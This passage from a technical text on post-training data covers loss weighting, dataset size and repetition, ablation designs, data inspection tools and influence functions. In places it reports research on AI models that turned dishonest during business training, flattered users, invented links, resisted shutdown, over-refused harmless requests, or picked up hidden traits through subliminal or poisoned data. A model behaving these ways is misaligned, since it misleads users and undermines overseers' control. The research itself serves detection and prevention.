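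Whether the share of examples or the share of tokens matters more depends on how the training program averages the loss. If $L_i$ is the summed loss on answer $i$, which has $|y_i|$ tokens, two common choices are

$$L_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_i L_i}{\sum_i |y_i|}, \qquad L_{\text{example}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_i \frac{L_i}{|y_i|}.$$

Averaging the loss over tokens gives a 900-token answer three times the weight of a 300-token one. Averaging over examples gives both answers the same weight, so each token of the short answer counts three times as much. The original mathematics slice therefore has about 25% of the weight under one formula and 10% under the other. The two formulas give the same result when a batch holds a single example, so batch size can also change how much long answers count.

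Datasets with the same number of examples can differ greatly in their number of tokens. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained nine Qwen and Llama models on four datasets from customers of their company, Baseten. Every run used 5,000 examples and one pass, but the datasets differed by a factor of 18 to 23 in trained tokens per example. Dataset choice explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final validation loss, measured on examples kept out of training, while learning rate and batch size each explained at most 7%.

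The team concludes that the number of tokens in a dataset determines how low the loss can go, because datasets with more tokens ended with a higher loss and improved less. But the four datasets cover four different tasks, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the number of tokens from the effect of task difficulty.

### Whether a thousand examples are enough

In 2023, the developers of LIMA fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on about a thousand carefully chosen examples. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes the result as a significant improvement, achieved without reinforcement learning or a model of human preferences. The idea behind LIMA was that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge in pretraining, so fine-tuning mostly teaches it how to present that knowledge.

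LIMA claimed that a small training set can be enough and that careful selection makes it so. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, tested both claims under controlled conditions. They trained 1,070 models from 12 base models with roughly 7 billion parameters each. In the main comparison, they used 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets. LIMA's examples produced no substantial gains over those from Alpaca and UltraChat, two less carefully selected general instruction sets. With three of the base models, the team also tried 20,000 examples and found no consistent gain in accuracy over 1,000.

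These results support the claim about small sets, at least on the team's benchmarks, but not the claim about careful selection. The best predictor of improvement was the base model's perplexity on the training data, which is the exponential of its average loss per token. Datasets with low perplexity, meaning the base model already assigned their text high probability, generally led to larger gains.

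In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025, first posted in 2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about size. They assembled SOS-Bench, a set of 152,380 test items with known answers on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to compare versions of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on different public datasets. A trend line against dataset size accounted for 93% of the variation in knowledge scores, 85% in instruction following and 76% in safety. When they added Mistral models, the figures fell to 72%, 70% and 57%. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, size accounted for only 28% of the variation among the Llama models.

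A large dataset helped much less when the prompts were all of one kind. A model trained on 2.83 million examples from Replete Coder, a coding dataset, scored 5.3% on coding, compared with 18.3% for Llama 3 Instruct, whose 3 million examples cover many subjects. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the diversity of prompts matters as well as their number. However, Meta's post-training of Llama 3 Instruct went beyond fine-tuning on example answers, so prompt diversity may not explain the whole gap.

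The trend with dataset size has a similar problem. Feuer and colleagues trained their own Llama models for two passes through the data or 10,000 steps, whichever came first, so models trained on smaller datasets also got fewer updates. They took other models from developers whose training settings weren't always available.

The two studies also varied dataset size in different ways. Harada and colleagues drew 1,000 and 20,000 examples at random from the same source, so the larger set mostly had more of the same kinds of prompt. Feuer and colleagues compared datasets from different sources, and the larger ones may also have been broader. Random draws from one source are a better test of whether the number of examples matters by itself, but these draws stopped at 20,000 examples, and many of the datasets in the SOS-Bench comparison are larger.

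O'Neill and colleagues also found that more data helped, although they measured validation loss instead of benchmark accuracy. Going from 5,000 to 15,000 fresh examples lowered the loss in every comparison, across three sizes of Qwen and two datasets. Each run made one pass through its data in batches of eight, so tripling the examples also tripled the training steps, from about 625 to 1,875.

### Repeating the same examples

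In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) kept the number of training steps fixed and varied the number of distinct examples, repeating smaller sets more times. They fine-tuned base models on long written reasoning, with answers of up to 10,000 tokens, using one example per step. A run of 51,200 steps could then be one pass through 51,200 examples or 128 passes through 400. The smaller sets were random subsets of the larger ones, so the total number of training tokens should have been similar in every run.

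The table shows average accuracy on two mathematics competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. The last column shows the share of training tokens that Olmo 3 ranked as the most likely next token.

| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Training tokens predicted by Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% | 75.7% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 84.1% |
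| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% | 98.0% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% | 100.0% |

Repeating the training data more than doubled Olmo 3's accuracy, and the gains stopped once the model had nearly memorised its training answers. The two Qwen models got worse after that point. The team had chosen the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so a poor learning rate doesn't explain why the single-pass models did so badly.

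Much of the improvement may come from the model learning to end its answers. After one pass, Olmo 3 finished only 24% of its answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. An unfinished answer usually has no final result to grade. Training on the same endings many times may teach a model to finish, even if its reasoning improves less than its scores.

O'Neill and colleagues give much more cautious advice. In their experiments, validation loss began to rise after about two passes through the data, output quality didn't improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise, but accuracy rose with it. The tasks probably explain part of the disagreement, because O'Neill's team trained on business tasks, where a model doesn't need to reason for thousands of tokens before producing its output.

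The experiments also measured different side effects. Kopiczko and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark, and found less forgetting with repeated examples than with fresh ones. They didn't test whether the models copied the style of the repeated answers. A model that can predict every token of 400 answers has presumably learned their layout and stock phrases too. Repetition is riskier when the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, since most of the harm Gekhman and colleagues found appeared in later passes through the data.

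### Few examples, wide effects

Tülu 3 sometimes wrongly names its own maker, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), as the creator of other companies' models. Murray and colleagues found only 220 prompts about the model's identity among the 940,000 examples in its fine-tuning data, or 0.02%. Of the 1,000 training answers most similar to the mistaken claim, 212 were responses to prompts about who created an AI model. Murray and colleagues didn't retrain Tülu 3 without these prompts, so the evidence that they cause the error is strong but indirect.

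As with Tülu 3's denials of true inventions, the slice's share of the whole mixture matters less than how many other examples ask similar questions. If another $c$ examples ask who made some other model and answer correctly, the share of such questions with "Ai2" as the answer is

$$\frac{220}{220 + c}.$$

With $c = 0$, the share is 100%. Adding 2,000 examples about other companies' models, for instance, would reduce it to 10% while enlarging the mixture by only 0.2%.

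Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters share the same fine-tuning data. Murray and colleagues measured three other unintended habits and found that every version had learned all three, the smallest most consistently.

### Deleting, replacing and reweighting

The simplest ablation is to delete a slice and retrain. In the mixture of 100,000 examples above, deleting the original mathematics slice would shorten two passes of training from 2,000 steps to 1,800 and reduce the average answer from 360 tokens to 300. A safety slice's share of the trained tokens would rise from 3% to 4%. If the new model refused more requests, the cause might be one of these changes rather than the loss of mathematics content.

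These side effects are smaller when the deleted slice is smaller. Deleting the 220 identity prompts would barely change the size of Tülu 3's mixture or the share of any other slice, so it would be a nearly clean test of what those prompts do. Deleting a large slice such as NuminaMath would be a less clean test because it would change both the size and the shares more.

Replacing the slice with neutral data avoids most of the side effects, and reweighting changes how much the slice counts without removing it. To reweight a slice, the developer multiplies its loss by a factor $w$, which makes its share of the token-averaged loss

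$$\frac{w\,n_s\ell_s}{w\,n_s\ell_s + \sum_{k \neq s} n_k\ell_k}.$$

With $w = 0.5$, the mathematics slice's share falls from 25% to 14%.

| Design | What stays fixed | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete, same number of passes | Passes over the remaining data | Total size, steps, other slices' shares |
| Delete, same number of steps | Steps | Total size, other slices' shares, passes over the remaining data |
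| Replace with neutral data | Number of examples, steps, passes, other slices' shares of examples | Whatever the new data teaches, and token shares unless the answers are equally long |
| Reweight the loss | Text, order, steps, passes | Other slices' shares of the loss, and possibly the size of each update |

Only replacement, of these designs, can hold the other slices' shares fixed, but the new data is never neutral in every respect. Harmless questions might be a neutral substitute for mathematics data when testing arithmetic, but they can also make a model refuse less often. Using two different replacements helps because an effect that appears with both is more likely to come from removing the original slice.

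Reweighting leaves the training text and its order unchanged, but lowering one slice's share of the total weight raises the others' shares. If the program doesn't divide by the new total weight, the total loss also shrinks. Adam, a common optimizer, partly cancels that reduction because it divides its updates by the recent size of the gradients. Showing a slice four times as often differs from setting $w = 4$ because it adds training steps or displaces other examples.

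The best design depends on the developer's decision. Deletion suits a developer who plans to release a model without the slice, because users will also experience the side effects of removing it. Replacement is better for finding out what the slice's content taught the model, and reweighting is better for deciding how much weight the slice should get. Testing whether two slices affect each other requires a factorial experiment, which a later section covers.

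A developer who suspects that one property of the answers is the cause can edit that property and keep the rest of the slice. Tülu 3 often ends its solutions to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Murray and colleagues retrained models on different numbers of these examples, with and without the phrase. Models fine-tuned without the phrase never used it, and how often the others used it depended on the mix. Runs with the same total number of these examples give the cleanest comparison, because only the closing phrase differs.

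## Inspecting a data set before training

A developer has to suspect that lists or lengths matter before thinking to count or compare them. OpenAI's check for verbal tics covered goblins because a researcher had happened to notice a few. Some newer methods search the data for differences that nobody has identified in advance and describe them in words, so that a person can decide whether a model should learn them.

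### Principles that explain the labels

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for inferring rules that would reproduce the labels in a set of preference pairs. A language model proposes candidate principles, such as choosing the answer that admits uncertainty. The method then uses an embedding model to group candidates with similar meanings and tests one principle from each group against the data. The principles that reproduce the labels well form a short "constitution" in plain language.

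To score a constitution $c$, a language model $M$ reads it and labels the pairs again:

$$\text{agreement}(c) = \frac{\text{pairs where } M, \text{ following } c, \text{ picks the original winner}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The aim is the highest agreement possible with at most $n$ principles.

High agreement doesn't prove that the annotators used those principles. "Choose the more thorough answer" and "choose the longer answer" select the same answer in most pairs, so their scores will be close whichever one the annotators had in mind. A model that already tends to choose answers with lists will also reproduce some of the labels without a constitution, and a developer needs that baseline to judge what the principles add.

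Rare properties are easier to miss. Suppose exactly one answer contains a list in 30% of pairs, and the labels favour that answer 65.5% of the time, as in Skywork. A rule that picks the answer with a list, and picks at random in the other pairs, would agree with the labels 54.7% of the time. For a cue that always determines the label but appears in only 0.1% of pairs, the same kind of rule would reach 50.05%. A constitution limited to ten principles would probably omit that cue. Yet Tülu 3 seems to have learned a false claim about who made other companies' models from 0.02% of its fine-tuning data.

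### Turning text into features

A language model represents each token as a long vector of numbers, and single numbers in that vector rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the vector $h$ from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j, \qquad f_j \ge 0 \text{ and mostly zero.}$$

Each direction $d_j$ is a feature, $f_j$ measures how active it is, and $b$ is a constant. Because only a few features can be active at once, many of them match something recognisable, such as bold text or religious doctrine. To label a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active and have a language model describe what the passages share.

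Researchers can compare how active each feature is in the chosen and rejected answers in preference data without naming the feature first. Movva and colleagues (2025) and other teams had already used interpretability tools to characterise data sets. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on the data to test their predictions.

Features can be too narrow to be useful. A large dictionary may split bold text into one feature for Markdown and another for LaTeX, so a search for either would find only some of the bold text. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features that tend to be active together and treat each group as one concept. A behaviour that matches no feature in the dictionary will still go unnoticed.

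### Predicting the effect of preference training

Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, the open post-training data for Olmo 3. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's example answers and trained a sparse autoencoder on the resulting model's activations. Then they ran every preference pair through both and looked for concepts that distinguish chosen from rejected answers in particular parts of the data. For a group of pairs $G$ and a concept $m$, they calculated

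$$\Delta_{G,m} = E_{i \in G}[u_{i,m}] - E_{i \notin G}[u_{i,m}],$$

where $u_{i,m}$ is how much more the chosen answer in pair $i$ expresses the concept than the rejected one does.

They used two searches to group the pairs. The first groups pairs by the topic of their prompts. It can show, for example, whether the labels favour refusals on dangerous requests, which is probably intended, or on harmless requests for advice, which would teach over-refusal. The second groups pairs by the concepts in their answers, ignoring which answer won, because using the winners to form the groups would have made the search circular. It keeps only effects that have the same direction in both halves of the data. Each search produces a ranked list of groups and concepts, with descriptions and sample texts for a person to check.

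Subtracting the average outside the group removes effects common to the whole data set. For example, chosen answers are often longer, and longer text activates more features. But a habit that the labels favour equally everywhere then scores zero, so a developer looking for general habits also needs the plain average of $u$.

To check the predictions, the team trained the model on Dolci's pairs with DPO and compared its answers to Dolci prompts before and after. The search by answers accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the concepts changed ($R^2 = 0.9$), and the search by prompts for 58%. Many of the prompt groups make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably. These are good results for average changes on familiar prompts, but they don't show whether the data changes behaviour on prompts unlike Dolci's.

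The searches also found specific problems. In some pairs the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request, and the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. It also refused fewer harmless ones, so the pairs seem to have made it more compliant in general. Other groups of pairs taught the model to flatter users who proposed speculative physics, write questionable fan fiction, recognise which benchmark a question came from, and add links to answers on sensitive topics. The team checked the links by hand and found the model had invented nearly all of them.

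### Filtering or offsetting a concept

A developer who knows about an unwanted concept has several ways to keep a model from learning it. The table describes four that Bhalla and colleagues tested.

| Method | What changes during training | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Examples or tokens with the concept are absent or count less | Worked well for formatting, less well for traits spread over a whole answer |
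| Reward shaping | The reward loses points for the concept | Most consistent at restoring refusals |
| Inoculation prompting | A temporary prompt asks for the concept | Worked on planted traits, but not consistently on refusals |
| Activation steering | The model's activations shift towards the concept | Worked on planted traits, but needed changes to work on refusals |

Reward shaping replaces the reward with

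$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y),$$

where $s$ measures how strongly the answer expresses the concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the deduction. The length penalties described earlier are a special case. Inoculation prompting and steering work differently. If the prompt already asks for flattery, a flattering answer is likely from the start, and the model has less to learn from it. The developer then removes the prompt when the model goes into use.

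The team first tried the methods on traits they had deliberately added to the data, such as cheerfulness, overconfidence and a habit of bringing up goblins. Rewriting the data for 5% of the prompts was enough to teach the model each trait. All four methods reduced the traits substantially, though by different amounts.

Dolci's own formatting patterns were harder to separate. When the team tried to reduce one pattern at a time, such as bold text, emoji or tables, the others usually became less common in the trained models' answers too. Some of the detectors may have been measuring style in general instead of the intended pattern. Detectors based on sparse autoencoder features had fewer side effects but also removed less formatting overall.

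The earlier equation for bias substitution gives another possible reason. Bold text and tables probably tend to appear together, so their covariance is positive and penalising one also lowers the other.

In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. Filtering can only stop the data from teaching a behaviour, but with reward shaping a developer can push the model towards the opposite behaviour by raising $\lambda$ far enough. In a separate experiment, reward shaping made a model more playful, but the model's accuracy on general benchmarks fell steadily as $\lambda$ increased.

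The methods did worst on behaviours that were each tied to one kind of prompt. DPO had increased all four of these behaviours, which involved physics, fan fiction, benchmarks and links. The best method for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable.

Inspecting the data from only one stage can mislead, as the fan fiction result shows. The team filtered examples of the behaviour out of the preference data, but DPO still made it somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the fine-tuning data. The model had probably learned the behaviour from these, and other preference pairs about fiction may have strengthened it.

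### Traits that no example shows

All of these methods look for a difference in the text or in a model's representation of it. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a trait passes from one model to another through data that has no visible connection to the trait. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model with a system prompt saying that it loves owls writes lists of random numbers. A copy of the original model is trained on those lists without the system prompt, and it says it loves owls when asked for its favourite animal.

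The number lists contain nothing about owls, so neither a reader nor a search for "owl" would find anything. A language model asked to propose principles would have no basis for one about owls.

Aden-Ali and colleagues suggest a general mechanism, which also applies to data that nobody wrote with a hidden trait in mind. They describe a behaviour by a system prompt $s$ that would produce it, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. For a training prompt $p$ with answer $r$, they compute

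$$\Delta_{p,r} = \log P_M(r \mid s, p) - \log P_M(r \mid p),$$

which measures how much more likely model $M$ is to give that answer when it has the system prompt. If the instruction makes an English answer 1% more likely, the score is about 0.01. For a preference pair, the score is that of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

Researchers scored the pairs in a general preference data set that contained no Spanish and kept the highest-scoring ones. A model trained on these pairs answered in Spanish. The same procedure also made models favor a particular animal or adopt the persona of an evil ruler, and the effects carried over between model families.

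### Why faint correlations add up

The explanation rests on an approximation. Aden-Ali and colleagues assume that vectors $\psi$ and $\phi$ exist for which

$$\log P_M(r \mid s, p) \approx \langle \psi(p,r), \phi(s) \rangle.$$

Every training example becomes one vector and every system prompt another, with perhaps 10,000 dimensions. They cite tests showing that the error of this approximation shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. Subtracting the same expression with an empty system prompt gives

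$$\Delta_{p,r} \approx \langle \psi(p,r), v \rangle, \qquad v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing).$$

The score therefore measures how far an example's vector points in the direction $v$ of the behaviour. An example about cooking has no apparent connection with Spanish, but its vector will usually point slightly towards $v$ or slightly away from it.

A calculation with random vectors shows why that can be enough. In 10,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length one typically have a correlation of about 0.01 in size. Suppose a selection rule keeps only examples with a positive correlation, which average 0.008. The sum of 10,000 such vectors extends about 80 units along $v$. In all the other directions the vectors mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 100 units. The correlation of the sum with $v$ is then

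$$\frac{80}{\sqrt{80^2 + 100^2}} \approx 0.62.$$

Without selection, the examples pointing towards $v$ and away from it would mostly cancel too, and the correlation would usually stay around 0.01. The calculation shows how a data set can point strongly towards a behaviour when no single example does, although real training examples aren't random vectors and training does more than add them up.

It also explains why reading a sample doesn't help, since 100 of the selected examples have a combined correlation with the behaviour of about 0.08.

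A developer who suspects a particular behaviour could check for it by comparing the average score in the selected data with the average in the pool the data came from. But this requires guessing the behaviour first, and nobody can test every possibility. The mechanism may also be weaker for example answers than for preference pairs. Aden-Ali and colleagues note that fine-tuning sets are often less diverse and already point strongly towards some other behaviour.

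### Ordinary data with side effects

*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes 6,575 small data sets that each change a model's behaviour in an unexpected way. They were made to measure how well people and models can predict such effects. Each set has about 150 prompts and answers. The eight target behaviours include acting distressed, resisting shutdown and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. The examples in one set answer everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on them responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

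A language model rated many of the sets to be just as natural as real data from Tülu 3. Machine-learning researchers who compared pairs of sets agreed with the model's ratings 54% of the time, disagreed 23% of the time and saw no difference the rest of the time.

In the main test, 21 researchers read samples from 64 of the sets and chose which of the eight behaviours each set would cause. Many sets cause more than one, so Ye and colleagues counted any behaviour the set caused as a correct answer. A random guess is right half the time by that measure. The table also shows a stricter measure, which counts only the behaviour the set was meant to produce.

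| What counts as correct | Chance | Researchers | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the set causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% overstates the frontier model's ability to predict a set's effects. When it missed the target behaviour, it usually answered that the set would make a model resist shutdown, which was true of 67% of the sets. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67%, more than the researchers did. Ye and colleagues think training on these sets makes the small test model engage with questions about shutdown that it used to deflect with a stock refusal. On the stricter measure, the frontier model was still right more than twice as often as the researchers.

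The researchers spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each set. They saw ten examples by default and opened more in about a third of the trials. A slower review might do better, but the researchers also had a list of eight possible effects to choose from, which a developer inspecting real data doesn't have. In another test, a frontier model had four guesses to name each set's effect without a list. For 19% of the collection, none of its guesses was close to the target behaviour.

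The effects often carry over to models other than the 1.7-billion-parameter one that the team used to find the sets. 72% of the sets raised the target behaviour in all five of the other models tested, which were Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Sets with less predictable effects transferred less often. The share that worked in all five was 84% for sets whose effect three automated auditors all predicted, and 53% for sets where all three failed. Some of the most surprising effects may therefore depend on quirks of one model.

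Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the team trained on the same data again. The team also searched for data sets with side effects, so the size of the collection doesn't show how common side effects are in ordinary data. In a large mixture, other examples might cancel an effect that 150 examples produce alone.

### Business skills and dishonesty

Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had unintentionally contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. It left this training out of the next model, Opus 4.8, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

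The difference showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates by email and sets prices. Andon Labs found no clear cases in Opus 4.8 of the worrying conduct that earlier models had shown. But Opus 4.8 fell for scams more easily, negotiated worse deals and made much less money. The table shows the final balances at two settings for how much effort the model puts into a task.

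| Effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 |

Opus 4.8 was also somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions planted in text from an outside source. Losing the practice with hostile agents could have contributed, though Anthropic doesn't make the connection. The company says it is working on training that improves business skills while keeping the model honest.

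Anthropic doesn't give an experiment or figures linking the training to the dishonesty. Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of removing that training. In the launch announcement, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. One would expect removing the training to improve honesty, but other changes could have produced this result.

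It is unclear whether anyone could have caught the problem by reading the data. Ye and colleagues call it a business skills data set, but Anthropic refers to training environments, in which a model typically acts and receives a reward. Before such training begins, an inspector can read the tasks and the scoring rules, but not what the model will do to score well. If bluffing a supplier earns more money, the dishonesty might appear only in the model's messages. To find it, an inspector would have to read samples from the training run.

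### What the text can't reveal

The hidden effects in this section depend on how the data was produced, which a developer can't reliably work out from the text afterwards. For example, the text may not show which model wrote the answers. In Dixit's experiment, training on Gemini's traces led to more leaks than training on Claude's traces for the same tasks. Some of the difference may come from visible habits in the traces and some from traits like the fondness for owls. A developer who hadn't recorded which model wrote each trace couldn't have made this comparison.

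The author model's instructions are just as easy to lose. The sentence about owls was in the system prompt, so a data set that stores only the user's prompts and the answers leaves it out. Two sets of number lists from the same model, one generated with that sentence and one without, could look alike but affect a model trained on them differently. The record therefore needs the full system prompt and the exact version of the author model.

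Developers also need to record the selection rule, because selection alone can skew a data set even if nobody edits an answer. "We kept the best 10%" is too vague. If a model scored the examples, the record should include the model's version, its prompt and the cutoff. The rejected examples are worth keeping too, because developers need them to compare the selected data with the original pool or to retrain on a random sample of the same size.

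## Tracing a change in behaviour to its cause

A problem in the training data sometimes first shows up as an odd answer from the finished model. The developer then needs to find out which prompts trigger the behaviour and which training examples caused it. Murray and colleagues built two tools for this, SURF and TURF, and used them on Tülu 3.

### Searching for prompts that go wrong

SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) starts from a written description of a fault, such as telling users they are wrong when they are right, and a list of prompt attributes, such as "the query is in Russian". Murray and colleagues took the attributes from Tülu 3's fine-tuning prompts.

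In each round, a language model writes about 360 new prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The model under test answers them, and a judging model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the fault. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from all rounds so far and gives each attribute $a$ the weight

$$w(a) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}} s_j \,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of kept prompts, $s_j$ is the score for prompt $j$ and $A_j$ is the set of attributes that went into it. The next round draws attributes in proportion to these weights.

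Suppose SURF has kept three prompts, with scores of 90, 80 and 40. The first two ask a yes-or-no question, the first and third are about science, and only the third is in Russian. The yes-or-no attribute then has a weight of 170 (90 + 80), science 130 (90 + 40) and Russian 40, so the next round draws them 50%, 38% and 12% of the time. An attribute that is in none of the kept prompts has no weight, so a search can settle early on one kind of failure. The team usually ran 15 searches in parallel to find more kinds.

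SURF needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models. The table shows the results for six commercial models from late 2025 and for Tülu 3. Each figure is the percentage of 75 search results in which the model showed the fault.

| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Contradicting a user who is right | Analysis that ignores the user's other needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
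|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

SURF searches for failures, so 100% for refusals means the search found many harmless prompts that the model refuses. The model may still answer most harmless prompts. A low figure can mean the fault is rare or the search missed it. Opus 4.5 also helped score the answers, so its own low figures call for some caution.

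To check that these were not one-off failures, the team took 45 prompts from each search, reworded each one in 20 ways, and sampled 100 answers to each version. Outside mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, and rewording lowered it only slightly. Adding Anthropic's published system prompts for its Claude models lowered those models' failure rates much more.

It can be hard to see why a model fails reliably on one wording of a question but not on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in all 20 samples to "Is 2+5=7?" and to "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Anthropic has not released Haiku's training data, so outsiders can't trace this error to particular examples.

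### From a bad answer to the training data

Tülu 3's data is public, and TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features) searches it for the source of a bad answer. A language model first lists ten attributes of the prompt and ten of the answer for every training example. An embedding model turns each attribute into a vector, and a clustering algorithm sorts the prompt attributes into 25,000 groups, so that "informal tone" and "casual register" fall in the same group.

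To trace a bad answer, TURF has one model list ten attributes of the answer without being told what is wrong with it. A model told the fault would tend to restate it ("didn't follow instructions") instead of describing what the answer contains. A second model, which is told the fault, picks the three attributes most responsible for it. For each of the three, TURF retrieves the 1,000 most similar answer attributes in the training data, looks up their prompts, and counts how many of the 1,000 have a prompt in each group $c$. This gives the hit count $h(c)$. The suspected trigger is the attribute of the failing prompt whose group has the highest count.

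In one case, the model was asked to explain mergesort, a sorting algorithm, in at most ten words and without code, but it gave a long answer full of code. Among the prompts TURF retrieved, 847 mentioned a programming concept, 312 mentioned Python and 3 were in Korean. This suggests that the programming topic triggered the code despite the instruction.

### Why a high count is only a hypothesis

The hit count measures how common a feature is among prompts with similar answers. A feature that most training prompts share would have a high count for any behaviour, so the count needs a baseline. Dividing by the feature's share of all training prompts gives the lift,

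$$\text{lift}(c) = \frac{h(c)/1000}{P(c)} \approx \frac{P(\text{behaviour} \mid c)}{P(\text{behaviour})},$$

which estimates how many times more often the training answers show the behaviour when the prompt has the feature.

A low count can then be stronger evidence than a high one. For Tülu 3's false claims about who made other models, the count was only 212, but identity prompts are so rare in its fine-tuning data that the lift is about 900. For unrequested code, the count for formal language was 831, but if a hypothetical tenth of all training prompts were formal, the lift would be only about 8.

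When several features occur in the same prompts, even a large lift doesn't show which one the model learned from. CodeAlpaca's prompts use formal words, are about programming and come from one source, and the model could have learned from any of these features. TURF also compares the answer only with the fine-tuning data, so it will return a suspected cause from that data even if the behaviour came from pretraining or a later reward.

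A developer can edit the prompt, for example by adding LaTeX to a mathematics problem, to test whether a feature triggers the behaviour in the finished model. But to identify the training examples that taught the model to respond that way, the developer has to change the examples and retrain, as Murray and colleagues did for the denials of true inventions.

### Estimating the effect of one example

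Retraining once for every suspicious example would cost far too much. Influence functions, as *Under the Influence* (2026) describes them, estimate how a model's predictions would change if it were retrained without a given example. For a model with weights $\theta$ trained on $n$ examples, removing example $z$ changes the weights to approximately

$$\theta_{-z} \approx \theta + \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

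Here $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the gradient of the loss on $z$, and $H$ is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves around $\theta$. Multiplying this change in the weights by the gradient of a behaviour, such as the log-probability of a refusal, gives the change in that behaviour.

For example, suppose a model with a single weight predicts one number, and training minimises half the mean squared error on the data 1, 2, 3 and 10. The best prediction is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on the last example is $4 - 10 = -6$ and $H = 1$, so the formula estimates that removing that example would move the prediction to $4 - 6/4 = 2.5$. The prediction would actually move to 2, the mean of the other three. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula treats the effect of removing an example as linear.

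For a language model with billions of weights, $H$ is too large to store, so practical methods approximate it or leave it out. One of the latter is TracIn, which *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) explains. It uses checkpoints saved during training and computes

$$\text{score}(z, v) = \sum_{\tau} \eta_\tau\, \nabla L(z, \theta_\tau) \cdot \nabla L(v, \theta_\tau),$$

where $v$ is a test example, $\theta_\tau$ the weights at checkpoint $\tau$ and $\eta_\tau$ the learning rate. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on $v$.

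According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), these scores are noisy in large models because the effect of one example spreads thinly over a vast number of weights, leaving a weak signal. A high score can also have the same problem as a high hit count. *Under the Influence* warns that it may come from a feature that merely occurs together with the one of interest.

Researchers usually test these methods by retraining models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the scores predict the results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) points out that randomness in training also affects those results, so predicting them well doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right examples. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which the scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers filtered or reweighted a language model's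 data. Different methods can also favour different examples, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) notes that someone could pick the method that supports a desired claim. Choosing the method before seeing any results would prevent that.

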